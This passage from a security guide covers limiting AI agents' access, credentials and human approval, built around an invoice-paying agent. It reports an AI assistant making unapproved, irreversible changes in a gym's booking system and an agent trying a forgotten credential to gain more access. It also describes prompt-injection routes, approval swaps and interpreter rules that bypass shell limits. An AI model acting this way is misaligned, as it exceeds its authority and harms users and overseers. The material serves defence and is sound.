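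### Access for one task at a time

Christodorescu and colleagues argue that least privilege fits agents poorly because it assumes a program with a fixed function. A reviewer can inspect a phone app's code to see whether the app needs the permissions it requests, but an agent has no such code because it works out a new sequence of actions for each request.

Follow-up requests make the problem harder, because untrusted text already in the agent's context may influence the new policy. The system could clear the context and derive a policy from the new request alone, but that would erase what the agent has just learned. Christodorescu and colleagues still support the principle, and call for policy languages that let software work out how a new rule changes the agent's overall access. Progent's solver is one attempt at this.

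Their argument applies most strongly to general assistants. The invoice agent's function is about as fixed as a phone app's, so its developer can write most of the policy in advance.

For less predictable agents, the usual approach is to grant access for one task and withdraw it afterwards. *Lingering Authority* (2026) applies this to the steps of a single coding task, in which an agent has to carry a timeout setting from one file into a second. The agent starts with access to the first file and its tests, gains access to the second file when it reaches that step, and loses that access when the step ends. The system grants only access that the task's rules already list, so it refuses the agent's request for an unrelated notes file.

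Noyan estimated how much access such limits remove, using an invented company with six departments and 15 permissions. The most dangerous permissions were given three times the weight of the least dangerous. Limits by department removed 27.9% of the weighted access. Adding a small model that chose permissions from each task's description raised this to 84.4%. But that model withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of the 100 test tasks, and the 84.4% includes access removed by such mistakes. Claude Haiku 4.5 withheld a necessary permission in only 11% of tasks, but it granted an unnecessary one in 42%, while the small model did so in 23% at the same settings. Noyan had decided in advance that a usable system should withhold necessary access in fewer than 10% of tasks, and neither model met that standard.

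Access is harder to limit when work recurs. The Frontier Model Forum describes an agent that updates a calendar every day from its user's inbox. If the user has to approve the same access each morning, the agent saves little effort, but if the access never ends, an attacker can use it at any hour. A company can partly avoid these problems by approving a rule once and letting software switch the access on and off. For example, the invoice agent's permission to pay could start when the morning batch opens and end when it closes. Someone would still need to review the rule from time to time, because the work it covers may change.

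### How users widen their own limits

A narrow policy interrupts people, and they respond by writing broader rules. Anthropic published figures on this in August 2026, when it explained why it was making auto mode the default in Claude Code. As of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule by hand that allows some shell commands to run without asking. Five percent allow any shell command, and another 43% have rules for whole interpreters, such as Python.

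It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. About 48% of active users have given the agent almost unlimited use of the shell in the first case, and about 24% in the second. Anthropic also reports that the share is growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

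An interpreter rule such as `Bash(python:*)` allows any command that begins with `python`. Python runs whatever program it receives, so a single command can delete a folder, read a credential file or send data to a website. It can also start other programs, including ones that the user's rules block. A rule against `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, does not help, because Python can delete files without it.

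Allowing one named script is safer only if the agent cannot edit the script. Otherwise, the agent can put any code into the file and run it under the rule.

When a rule allows Claude Code to run an interpreter such as Python, a sandbox still restricts what the interpreter can reach. But under the default settings, the same rule also approves retrying a blocked command outside the sandbox. Administrators who cannot stop people from writing such rules should at least disable these retries.

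Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, because commands that match them would otherwise skip its permission classifier. The rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user switches to another mode, so a company that wants to remove them permanently has to delete them.

### Tools that change after approval

A policy can also become too broad without anyone editing it. After a person approves a tool, its supplier may add functions, change what an existing function does or rewrite the description that the model reads. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a compromised tool can run malicious code and that its output can carry a prompt injection.

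Web browsers partly solve this problem by letting a site's developer record a fingerprint of an outside script and refusing to run the script if it has changed. Christodorescu and colleagues note that agents currently lack comparable protection for the instructions they load from outside. SEAgent has the same weakness, since its labels are fixed and it assumes that tools come from a trusted supplier. If a tool labelled "read" gains the power to write, SEAgent still treats it as harmless.

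An agent might add a tool itself. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) cites a 2025 flaw in the coding agent Cursor that let injected text make the agent create a new tool configuration. The attacker could then run code on the user's machine. A policy does not protect a system if the agent can edit the files that define its tools, so a sandbox should make those files read-only.

As precautions, the Frontier Model Forum describes taking tools from a directory of vetted ones and testing any others in a sandbox before giving them real data. A company can also record a fingerprint of each tool's code, description and list of arguments and, if any of them changes, disable the tool until someone has reviewed it. Denial by default blocks a function that an update adds under a new name, because no rule allows it, but doesn't help when the supplier changes what an existing function does.

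Fingerprints do not work well for a tool that runs on its supplier's server, because the code can change while the description stays the same. The company has to rely on limiting the tool's access instead. If the accounting connector's credential can only read purchase orders, a later version cannot use it to edit supplier records.

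## Give the agent its own identity and short-lived credentials

A company can undo a careful policy for its agent by letting the agent log in as an employee, whose account can do far more. In its *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), the OpenID Foundation, which maintains online login standards, calls this practice the most pressing security threat to agent systems. People hand agents their passwords, access keys and session cookies because it is the quickest way to get an agent working.

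### What goes wrong with a borrowed login

An agent that uses a person's login gets all of that person's access, which breaks least privilege. An accountant's login might let the invoice agent open payroll files and edit supplier records, neither of which it needs to do.

Letting an agent log in as an employee also breaks accountability, because every log entry carries the employee's name. Members of the OpenID Foundation's group report that private equity firms run assistants that log in to email and document stores as one of the partners. Some insurers have agents that decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. If one of those agents wrongly refuses a claim, the log can't show whether the adjuster or the agent did it. Software that looks for stolen accounts also works less well, since it relies on each account belonging to one person with fairly steady habits. And the company can't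 shut the agent out without locking out the employee.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agent identity, describes the same problem with agents that run on an employee's computer under that employee's account. NIST recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, linked to the user or system that operates it.

What counts as one agent is less obvious. The OpenID Foundation's group distinguishes five identities: the software, the running copy of it, the context that shapes its behaviour, the holder of the credential, and the person the agent acts for. Two copies of the same software may behave quite differently if they have different system prompts, and current identity standards have no way to record that. A useful log entry for the invoice agent would include at least the software version, the morning's run and the accountant who started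 it.

### The confused deputy

An agent with its own identity can still misuse its authority on someone else's behalf. Norm Hardy named this problem in a 1988 paper, *The Confused Deputy*. A compiler on a shared computer had permission to write usage statistics to a system folder. A user asked it to save debugging output to a file in that folder, which held the billing records. The user had no permission to change the file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records. The compiler ran with both its own authority and the user's, and the system had no way to determine which one should apply to that file.

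The invoice agent can fail in the same way. For example, a warehouse clerk who is allowed to record deliveries but not to authorise payments might tell the agent that Northgate Paper's delivery has arrived and ask it to pay the invoice. If the payment system checks only the agent's credential, it will send the money, because the agent is allowed to pay.

The payment system therefore needs to identify who is acting and for whom. OAuth access tokens have a field for each. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026), a draft set of best practices, requires the receiving system to use both fields when deciding whether to allow a request. The payment system would then check the clerk's name as well as the agent's, and refuse the request.

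This check does not stop prompt injection. If malicious instructions in an invoice take over the agent during a batch that the accountant started, the agent's request still carries the accountant's name and looks legitimate. So the credential also has to limit what the request can do.

### From the accountant's request to one payment

OpenAI recommends issuing a token for each task and exchanging it for narrower credentials as the work proceeds. Combined with the OAuth methods that Kasselman and colleagues describe, the invoice agent's chain could look like this:

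1. **The agent proves what it is.** When its virtual machine starts, a company service checks that the machine is running the approved software. It then issues a short-lived credential tied to a cryptographic key. This identifies the agent but gives it no right to pay anyone.
2. **The accountant starts the task.** The accountant logs in and asks the agent to process the morning's invoices. The company's authorisation server, which issues access tokens, creates a task token that names the accountant, this run of the agent and the permitted work.
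3. **The harness exchanges the token.** When the agent proposes a payment, the harness presents the task token and requests a credential for that payment. The server checks the request against the company's policy before issuing anything.
4. **The payment system checks again.** It verifies the credential and looks up the order before it sends the money.

For the $640 that Northgate Paper has billed against order 1182, the last credential might contain:

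```
agent:        invoice-agent, morning run
on behalf of: accountant
accepted by:  payment gateway
action:       pay Northgate Paper for order 1182
amount:       at most $640
expires:      5 minutes after issue
uses:         1
```

The payment gateway is a small service that the company runs between the agent and the bank. The company needs it if the bank accepts only a fixed key, because the gateway can hold that key and accept the narrower credential from the agent.

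As with the payment policy, the server must take the supplier and the unpaid balance from the company's records, not from the model. Kasselman and colleagues expect a planning step to turn a plain-language task into specific permissions, but their draft does not cover how to do this. The company must work out this step, the hardest part of least privilege, itself.

The second check matters because a policy in the harness controls only the calls that pass through the harness. A thief with the bank's key could call the bank directly and spend up to the $20,000 daily limit, while a thief with the credential above could only make the company pay Northgate the $640 it already owes. The order may also change during those five minutes, for example if a colleague cancels it.

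Two additions to OAuth support such credentials. Rich Authorization Requests let a program ask for a detailed permission instead of a broad one such as "make payments". Transaction tokens, which are still in draft, carry transaction details, such as the amount, through a company's internal services. Kasselman and colleagues describe an attacker who finds an ordinary access token in a log file and reuses it with a larger amount. The attacker could not do this with a transaction token, because it is valid only for the original details.

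Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, compares them to cash. DPoP, an existing OAuth mechanism, ties the token to a key, and the program must prove that it holds the key each time it uses the token. A thief who copies only the token cannot use it. Malicious code on the agent's machine may still be able to use the key, so the token also needs narrow permissions.

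The OpenID Foundation's group recommends that tokens for most agent operations last only minutes. Its members had seen companies store tokens that lasted four months and were therefore little different from permanent keys. With short lifetimes, every agent depends on the server that issues its tokens and stops within minutes if that server fails, so the company has to run the server as reliably as the payment system itself.

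### Keep secrets outside the model's context

Kasselman and colleagues state that the language model must not have access to the agent's credentials. A model can repeat anything in its context, so a prompt injection could make it put a key in an email. A saved transcript would also contain the key. The model therefore only proposes the payment, and the harness attaches the credential, much as the proxy for Claude Code's cloud version attaches the real GitHub token.

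Secrets can still reach the model by other routes. NIST notes that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs, where an agent may read them. An agent with narrow permissions might find a forgotten credential and use it to gain more access, as Anthropic's agent tried to do after its login error. A company should remove old keys from the agent's environment before relying on the new identity.

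An agent can also ask the user for a secret. The Model Context Protocol's elicitation feature lets a tool request more information from the user through the agent, and NIST warns that this could include a password. The protocol's specification advises against using elicitation for sensitive information, but a user eager to finish a task may type the password anyway. OAuth avoids the need to give the agent a password, because the user logs in on the authorisation server's own page and the agent receives only a token.

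Access to the model itself was a practical obstacle to using short-lived credentials. In March 2026, the OpenID Foundation's group noted that most model services, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, still required a fixed key for direct access. Companies that wanted to keep such keys away from their agents had to run a gateway just for that purpose.

A manipulated model that can't see the credential can still propose a bad payment, and the harness will attach a valid credential if the policy allows the call.

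### When one agent delegates to another

The invoice agent might send a badly scanned invoice to a second agent that specialises in reading documents. If it forwards its own task token, the second agent could request payments too. The invoice agent should instead exchange its token for a new one that lets the second agent read only that file, for a few minutes.

When one agent delegates a subtask to another, the second agent should receive only permissions that the first agent holds, the subtask needs and the second agent's policy allows. The OpenID Foundation's group recommends reducing authority at every step of a chain, so that no agent can do more than the one that called it. Otherwise a chain can combine permissions that no single person should hold together, such as one agent's access to email and another's to the financial systems.

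Delegation can also create confused deputies. Suppose a third agent makes payments for any agent in the company that asks. An attacker who takes over the document reader could ask it to pay a false invoice. The payment agent should act only on the authority that comes with each request, so it would refuse this one because the document reader has no authority to pay.

Narrowing each token does not by itself prevent overpayment. Order 1182 has $900 unpaid, and the invoice agent could give two helpers permission to pay up to $900 each. Neither helper would have more authority than the invoice agent, but together they could pay $1,800. The payment gateway therefore has to count both payments against the same $900 balance.

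Current OAuth-based standards do not fully express these chains:

- **Proof that authority has shrunk.** Bearer tokens usually carry a fixed list of permissions. According to *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), often only the issuer's policy prevents a later agent from gaining more than an earlier one. An outside company that receives the token can't verify this from the token alone.
- **The full chain.** A request may pass from a person to a personal agent, then to a specialised agent and on to an outside service's agent. The OpenID Foundation's group warns that the final service may see only the last agent. Transaction tokens address part of this, but in March few systems supported them.
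- **Several users at once.** An agent may serve a chat channel with twelve members who have different permissions. If it can use only the access they all share, it may be unable to help most of them. If it can use everything that any of them may see, one member can use it to read another's files.

The first two gaps matter most between organisations. Within one company, a single authorisation server can issue every token, compare each with the one before and record the chain.

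Recording more about the chain can also expose the user. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, gives the example of someone who tells an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The airline doesn't need all of that. Stable identifiers could also let different services connect one person's activities. Flanagan adds that a service can verify an agent's authority without knowing who granted it. A company can keep the full chain in its own logs and send outsiders only what they need to decide on the request.

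### The state of the standards in late 2026

No finished standard covers the whole chain. The most developed general proposal is a draft by Kasselman and colleagues, who work at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta. It treats an agent as a workload, meaning a running program that needs its own verifiable identity, and combines existing standards without defining a new protocol. By September 2026, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, had adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version, known as AIMS. The group is still working on the text and has not approved it as a standard.

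Other proposals compete or overlap with AIMS. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) explains that two of them share the name AAuth. Dick Hardt's is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, while Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's would extend OAuth. In *Workload Authorization Grant*, Campbell (2026) and co-authors at Anthropic and OpenAI propose letting a service trust an agent platform once and then accept its agents without registering each one. Their draft covers agents that act on their own behalf, not agents that act for a user, so it would not cover the clerk's request.

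Work on tracing delegation is at an earlier stage. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) proposed an IETF session on how to audit agents that act for users across several services. The IETF declined the request in July, but a session on the subject took place at its later meeting in San Francisco.

The OpenID Foundation's group also wants a way for organisations to decide whose agents and tools to trust. It suggests OpenID Federation, in which recognised authorities vouch for other parties through signed records. This could replace each company's manually maintained list of trusted partners, but the group acknowledges that the approach does not address prompt injection.

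NIST is working on guidance for applying standards, separately from its wider consultation on agent security. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a demonstration project, and NIST took comments until 2 April. It asked, among other things, whether an agent's identity information should be fixed or change with each task, and how to issue, update and revoke the agent's keys. NIST followed the August post with a second in October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), and plans further publications.

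People in the field disagree about how much is missing from existing standards. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, by a co-author of the AIMS draft, argues that the necessary standards already exist and need to be combined. This is mostly right for a company that runs its own agents on its own systems, because it can already give each agent an identity, issue short-lived tokens and check them at a gateway. The argument is weaker for agents that cross company boundaries, because the recipient has to verify a chain of authority it did not issue.

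### Stopping an agent and revoking its access

Stopping an agent does not revoke the tokens it has obtained or passed on. Work that another system has already accepted can also continue after a token is revoked. OpenAI therefore treats stopping an agent and revoking its tokens as separate operations, and recommends that responders be able to do both.

For example, the invoice agent obtains the credential for the $640 payment at 9:00 and passes it to a helper that makes payments. At 9:01, the accountant notices that Northgate has billed for paper it never delivered. Shutting down the invoice agent's machine leaves the helper with a credential that works until 9:05. If the gateway has already sent the payment order to the bank, revoking the credential won't recall the order.

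| Action | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Stop issuing credentials | New credentials for this run | The agent, with the credentials it already holds |
| Stop the agent | Its next steps | Helpers, and any credentials it passed on |
| Revoke issued credentials | Later requests, wherever the receiving system learns of the revocation | Requests that a system has already accepted |
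| Cancel the payment at the bank | A payment the bank has not yet sent | Nothing further from this payment, but money already sent is gone |

A responder should first stop the agent from getting new credentials, because a running agent could otherwise replace each one the responder revokes. This step includes revoking refresh tokens, which a program uses to get new access tokens and which may remain active after a task ends. Because the agent has its own identity, the company can revoke that identity without locking out the accountant or stopping other agents.

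How quickly revocation works depends on how the receiving system checks tokens. It can verify a signed token by itself, which is simple, but it then can't detect a revocation unless it receives a signal. It can also check each token with the authorisation server. Revocation then takes effect at the next request, but every request depends on that server. Kasselman and colleagues suggest the Shared Signals Framework, an OpenID standard for sending security alerts between systems. Systems that receive an alert must stop accepting the revoked access and discard any saved permission decisions based on that access.

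Kasselman and colleagues also present short lifetimes as an alternative to explicit revocation, while the OpenID Foundation's group wants both. The choice should depend on how much harm an agent can do before its credential expires. A five-minute lifetime is acceptable for a single-use credential that can pay one known supplier $640, but too long for one that can read every customer record, because an agent could copy most of the records in that time.

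## Place human approval where it matters

Revoking a credential can't bring back money that has left the account, so a person has to review some payments before they go out. Meta's Rule of Two calls for approval or another reliable check when an agent has all three risky properties, but it doesn't specify which actions a person should approve.

### Sorting actions into four classes

The designer can start from the map of the agent's tools and ask three questions about each action:

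1. Can the company reverse it, and would anyone notice in time that it needed reversing?
2. How large is the effect, in money, records or people?
3. Does the effect leave the organisation?

The third question matters even for actions that seem minor and easy to reverse, such as booking a class. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval and could not reverse the removal. After the incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised people to review and approve what their agents do.

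The answers place each action in one of four classes:

| Class | What the software does | Suitable actions | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Carries out the action and logs it | Small, reversible and internal | Look up a purchase order |
| Notify | Carries it out and adds it to a list that a person soon reviews | Effects that an enforced limit keeps small | Pay $640 against an order with $900 unpaid |
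| Ask | Holds the action until a person agrees | Large, irreversible or external effects that the task may need | Renew a subscription |
| Block | Refuses | Effects the task never needs | Forward the inbox |

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) calls the second arrangement post-execution review. It works only if the reviewer looks before the damage grows, so the accountant's morning check of the previous day's payments is better than a monthly report.

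*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a stricter rule. An agent escalates an action if the estimated chance of success is below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a spending limit. Under this rule, the invoice agent would have to ask about every payment, however small, because the company may not get the money back. Asking every time is unnecessary when a person has already approved the purchase through a purchase order and the policy caps the payment at the unpaid balance.

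A model's confidence that an action will succeed should also never be a reason to skip a checkpoint, since a manipulated model can be confident and wrong. Low confidence can be a reason to add one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when approval is necessary.

The designer must also decide how to handle actions that no rule covers. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a policy that applies blocking rules first, then rules that allow actions, and sends everything else to a person. That suits a general assistant, whose users make unpredictable requests. The invoice agent's policy instead blocks unlisted calls, because an agent with one fixed job is more likely to make such a call through a mistake or an attack than because the job requires it.

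### One approval from start to finish

For the renewal of the document-signing subscription, the approval could proceed as follows:

1. **The agent proposes a payment.** It calls `pay` for $480 without an order number.
2. **Software outside the model holds the call.** The policy assigns it to a manager who can sign contracts. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes saving the complete call at this point, so that its arguments cannot drift before it runs. The agent learns that the payment is pending and carries on with other invoices.
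3. **The manager sees the effect, the resource and the destination.** OpenAI recommends showing all three, because the name of a familiar service reveals little about what a call will do.
4. **The manager agrees.** The software ties the approval to this exact call and gives it an expiry time.
5. **The software checks the call again and runs it.** The company's authorisation server issues a credential for this one payment, and the payment gateway uses up the approval.
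6. **The software records what happened.** The log connects the request, the manager's answer and the bank's response.

The manager's screen might show:

```
effect:        renews the document-signing contract for 12 months
amount:        $480, from the company's main account
destination:   the supplier's bank account on file
reason to ask: no purchase order covers this payment
reversible:    no, once the bank has sent the money
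requested by:  invoice-agent, morning run, for the accountant
answer by:     17:00 today
```

The first line has to come from the contract on file, because if the agent wrote it, a manipulated agent could describe the renewal as an ordinary bill. An approved call can still have effects the approver was not shown, so the software should work out the effects from the systems the call will change and mark any it cannot determine.

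OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance, sets requirements for these steps in its verification standard for AI systems. In the relevant chapter, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, the first of three levels requires a pause before privileged or irreversible actions. The second level requires approval requests to show every argument in full, and approvals to be single-use, expire, and apply only to the exact arguments, requester and context. A product that meets only the first level may therefore pause for approval and then run something other than what the person approved.

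In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) found this flaw by testing a working system. An early version checked the description of an approved action but not the file that would run. In two of seven tests, swapping the file after approval made the system delete a decoy file. Once the system compared the file's exact contents with the approved version, none of the seven swaps ran. Another version blocked 77.8% of attempts to reuse an old approval, and making approvals single-use raised this to 100%.

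The log also needs testing. When two processes wrote to Jing's log at the same time, 9.7% of the records disappeared, and with eight processes, 31.3% disappeared. Locking the file during each write stopped the losses but made writing about 4.5 times slower.

A log should show whether a person answered, since some software, such as the system described in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026), can approve calls automatically. The company's own log may not be enough for an outside party, such as a bank, that wants evidence of human approval. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a draft posted with the IETF in August, proposes a signed record of one person's approval of one exact action, which other organisations could check for themselves.

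### When nobody answers

An unanswered approval request should count as a refusal. Otherwise, an attacker could get approval by arranging for the request to arrive at night, when nobody is likely to answer. Jing's system denies a request that goes unanswered for a fixed time, and its log doesn't attribute the denial to any individual.

The company needs separate time limits for the request and the approval. The subscription request can wait until the end of the day, but once the manager agrees, the approval should last only minutes because the price or the supplier's details may change. If either expires, the agent has to submit a new request, which the software checks against current records.

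Refusal can also cause problems, since the subscription may lapse while the manager is on holiday. The software can send a reminder, then pass the request to a deputy with the same authority. It should not make the accountant the deputy just because the accountant is online.

In some jobs, waiting for human approval is more dangerous than acting without it. For example, an agent that watches for break-ins may find a stolen credential in use at three in the morning. OpenAI advises limiting automatic responses to containment actions that people have approved in advance and kept within clear bounds. These could include suspending the stolen credential, but not shutting down the payment system.

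### Prompts, plans, questions and interruptions

The subscription request is a permission prompt, the most common form of approval in current products. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 pause for approval while working. Most of these systems ask about single commands or tool calls. Some show little more than a request to allow the action, and others show the raw command, which a programmer can judge but an accountant probably can't.

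Many products let the approver choose "always allow", which widens the agent's access with each click. A few let the approver edit the call first, so a manager could cut a twelve-month renewal to one month. The software must then tie the approval to the edited call.

Three other forms of oversight give a person a chance to step in at different moments:

| Form | When it happens | What it can catch | What it can miss |
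|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | Before one action | A wrong recipient, amount or file | Harm spread over many harmless-looking actions |
| Plan review | Before the work starts | A misunderstood task or an unnecessary step | Wrong values that the agent finds later |
| Question from the agent | When the agent notices a doubt | An ambiguous instruction | A mistake the agent is confident about |
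| Interruption | While the agent works | A pattern across several steps, such as repeated payments | Fast actions, or work nobody is watching |

In **plan review**, a person checks the agent's overall approach. Claude Code has a mode in which the agent can only read files and ask questions until it has presented a plan. Anthropic acknowledges that this works only if the plan is short enough for people to read. A reviewer also can't tell from a plan to "pay every invoice that matches an order" whether one of those invoices is false. Software should therefore compare each later step with the approved plan. CaMeL's interpreter does this by running only the program written at the start. Devin, a coding agent, adds a second checkpoint, where a person reviews the finished code before it is added to the project.

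An agent can ask questions to resolve doubts that no fixed rule anticipated. On the most complex tasks in Anthropic's data, Claude asked for clarification on 16.4% of turns, more than twice the rate on the simplest tasks. As tasks got harder, these questions increased faster than human interruptions did. This suggests that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, though Anthropic cautions that it may not always stop at the right moments.

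An answer to a question should not count as permission. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a personal agent that treats permission requests and questions as separate kinds of pause, and returns the answer to a question to the model as ordinary information. For example, a false invoice might lead the agent to ask, "Northgate has changed banks, so should I use the new account?" An employee who answers "yes" may only mean that the agent should use whatever account is correct, so the payment still has to pass the policy.

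**Interruption** works only if someone is watching and the action is slow enough to stop. Claude Cowork divides a long task into visible subtasks so the user can redirect the agent midway. An accountant might notice the agent preparing a third payment to the same supplier, but stopping the agent won't reverse the first two.

A designer can combine these forms and reserve prompts for riskier calls. A research system called RTBAS estimates risk and prompts the user only about risky calls. According to Wang and colleagues, it prevented every targeted attack in its tests with a 2% loss of usefulness. None of the 21 products used RTBAS. Codex, another coding agent, takes a similar approach, prompting the user only when an action would cross the boundary of its sandbox.

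### Separation of duties

An approval step achieves little if the party that proposes an action can also approve it. Separation of duties, a rule from accounting and finance, forbids this for sensitive actions. For example, one employee might prepare a payment and another release it.

The obvious way to apply Saltzer and Schroeder's two-key principle to agents is to have the agent propose an action and a person approve it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also suggest giving agents separate roles, such as reading material and carrying out actions. They would let several agents jointly approve moderate-risk actions, and require a person's approval as well for high-risk ones.

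Approval by other agents is a weaker form of separation. Agents can approve their own requests "by routing through each other", according to an industry analysis that Jing quotes. Two agents built on the same model may also accept the same false invoice. A second agent is a more useful check if it has its own credentials, takes no instructions from the first, and compares the proposed payment with the company's records.

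The rule applies to people as well. A dishonest accountant who starts the morning batch and approves every exception can use the agent to pay a friend's company. The software records who started the run, so it can refuse that person's approval for large payments and send the request to someone else.

### Measured results for one governed agent

Jing tested separation of duties in software that controls an agent on a Windows computer. A planner drafts each action, and a policy gate returns allow, ask or deny. An executor runs only what the gate has cleared, and an auditor reviews the log afterwards. The agent cannot change the gate's rules or the log. It can submit an action as command text or as a structured record. The record names the operation and the full file path, so the gate doesn't have to interpret a command.

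The benchmark has 313 cases, including ordinary tasks, openly dangerous commands, disguised ones and attempts to misuse approvals. The attack figures below cover 117 disguised commands that could run.

| System | Disguised attacks permitted | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 98.3% | 0 of 54 |
| Gate that checks command text | 43.6% | 0 of 54 |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0 of 54 |
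| All four roles and a sandbox | 7.7% | 6 of 54 (11.1%) |

The sandbox accounts for the last large drop in successful attacks. It stopped actions that the gate failed to recognise, such as writing to a protected folder through an unusual form of its path. Approval rules therefore need partitioning to block the actions they miss.

Jing's figures count every "ask" as though the action went ahead, as it would if the agent could approve its own requests. They therefore do not measure how well people approve actions, and a careful person might stop some of the attacks that remain.

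The 7.7% also comes partly from a simulation of the sandbox. Jing ran 94 of the disguised commands against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable test, five (7.6%) took effect. The rates are almost identical, but the simulation had predicted that different commands would take effect. One of the five deleted a file outside the agent's workspace because the sandbox did not restrict deletions on a second drive.

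The refusals in ordinary work came from a mismatch between the two controls. The gate allowed some file operations outside the folder where the sandbox permitted writing, so an action could pass the gate and then fail. A deployer could avoid some of these refusals by giving both controls the same list of folders. The test included only 54 ordinary tasks, so the true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 22%.

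Jing also tested the simpler alternative of telling a model to seek approval before doing anything dangerous. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra each judged 150 cases five times. Together they permitted 78.1% of the openly dangerous commands and 94.7% of the disguised ones. These figures again count a request for approval as permission, so they include cases in which a model followed the instruction and requested approval.

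The variation between runs is stronger evidence against relying on the prompt. Jing set the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, but the five answers to the same case still agreed only 48.7–71.3% of the time. The gate always gives the same answer to the same action under the same policy. Anyone who tests a model-dependent checkpoint should therefore repeat each case several times, because a correct answer may not recur.

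### Three checkpoints for the invoice agent

The invoice agent needs approval at three points:

1. **The payment exceeds $2,000 or the order's unpaid balance.** An accountant who did not start the run sees the invoice beside the order, with the difference marked.
2. **The payment creates a new obligation.** A manager who can sign contracts sees what the company would be agreeing to and for how long.
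3. **The invoice gives a bank account that differs from the one on file.** An employee calls the supplier on the number already in the records, and a second employee approves the change. If the agent overlooks the difference, the payment goes to the old account, which is usually easier to put right than a payment to an attacker.

In an invented example, a plausible mix of 100 invoices arrives over five working days. The strict rule requires human approval before every payment and every change of account, while the selective rule requires it only at the three checkpoints.

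| Invoices | Prompts under the strict rule | Prompts under the selective rule |
|---|---|---|
| 85 that fit their orders and are for $2,000 or less | 85 | 0 |
| 10 above $2,000 or the unpaid balance | 10 | 10 |
| 4 without an order | 4 | 4 |
| 1 routine invoice with a new bank account | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | **101** | **15** |

If each prompt takes two minutes, the strict rule takes almost three and a half hours and the selective rule takes half an hour, plus five morning reviews of the payments already made. The time saved depends on how consistently the company records its orders. If 26 of the invoices that matched their orders had instead arrived without one, raising the number without orders from four to 30, the selective rule would produce 41 prompts. The company could reduce that number by getting purchases approved before the invoices arrive.

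Under the selective rule, nobody checks 86 of the payments before they go out, and up to $20,000 could be wrongly paid before the next morning's review. The strict rule would catch a bill for undelivered paper only if the approval prompt showed whether the paper had arrived. If the company keeps that record, the policy can check every invoice against it and send only the mismatches to the accountant.

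## Check whether human approval works

The invoice agent's checkpoints protect the company only if the accountant and the manager notice a bad request. People who answer many permission prompts give them less and less attention, a decline called approval fatigue. Anthropic measured this decline in a study it published in August 2026, a week before it made a permission classifier the default in most Claude Code plans.

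### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and answered an agent's permission prompts. They knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

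The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. It blocked 800 that the tester had approved, while testers refused only six that it allowed. The other two cells follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
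| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the classifier could block a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

The testers were also weakest on the commands that the classifier missed, apparently because some harmful commands were hard for both to detect. They refused 14.6% of the commands it blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses instead of six.

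These totals depend on how a designer combines the classifier with human approval. If the classifier only flags commands, a person can still approve them. Testers who answered as they did in the study would have approved 800 of the 937 flagged commands and blocked the other 137. A warning from the classifier would probably make people more careful, but the study did not test this.

People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, because even early on people approved about five in six of these commands. If a company reduces the number of prompts, for instance by adding a sandbox, its employees will probably still miss most of the dangerous commands that remain.

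### How far the result carries over

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. A developer who sees a command that would delete their own database may read it more carefully. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

The study also measured only one kind of error. A tester who refused every prompt would have scored 100%, and Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers refused. Anthropic sells the product that replaces the prompts, so it had an interest in the result. Still, the gap is so large that these limitations would not easily reverse it. If developers on real projects stopped such commands at three times the testers' rate, they would stop about 41% of them, less than half the classifier's rate.

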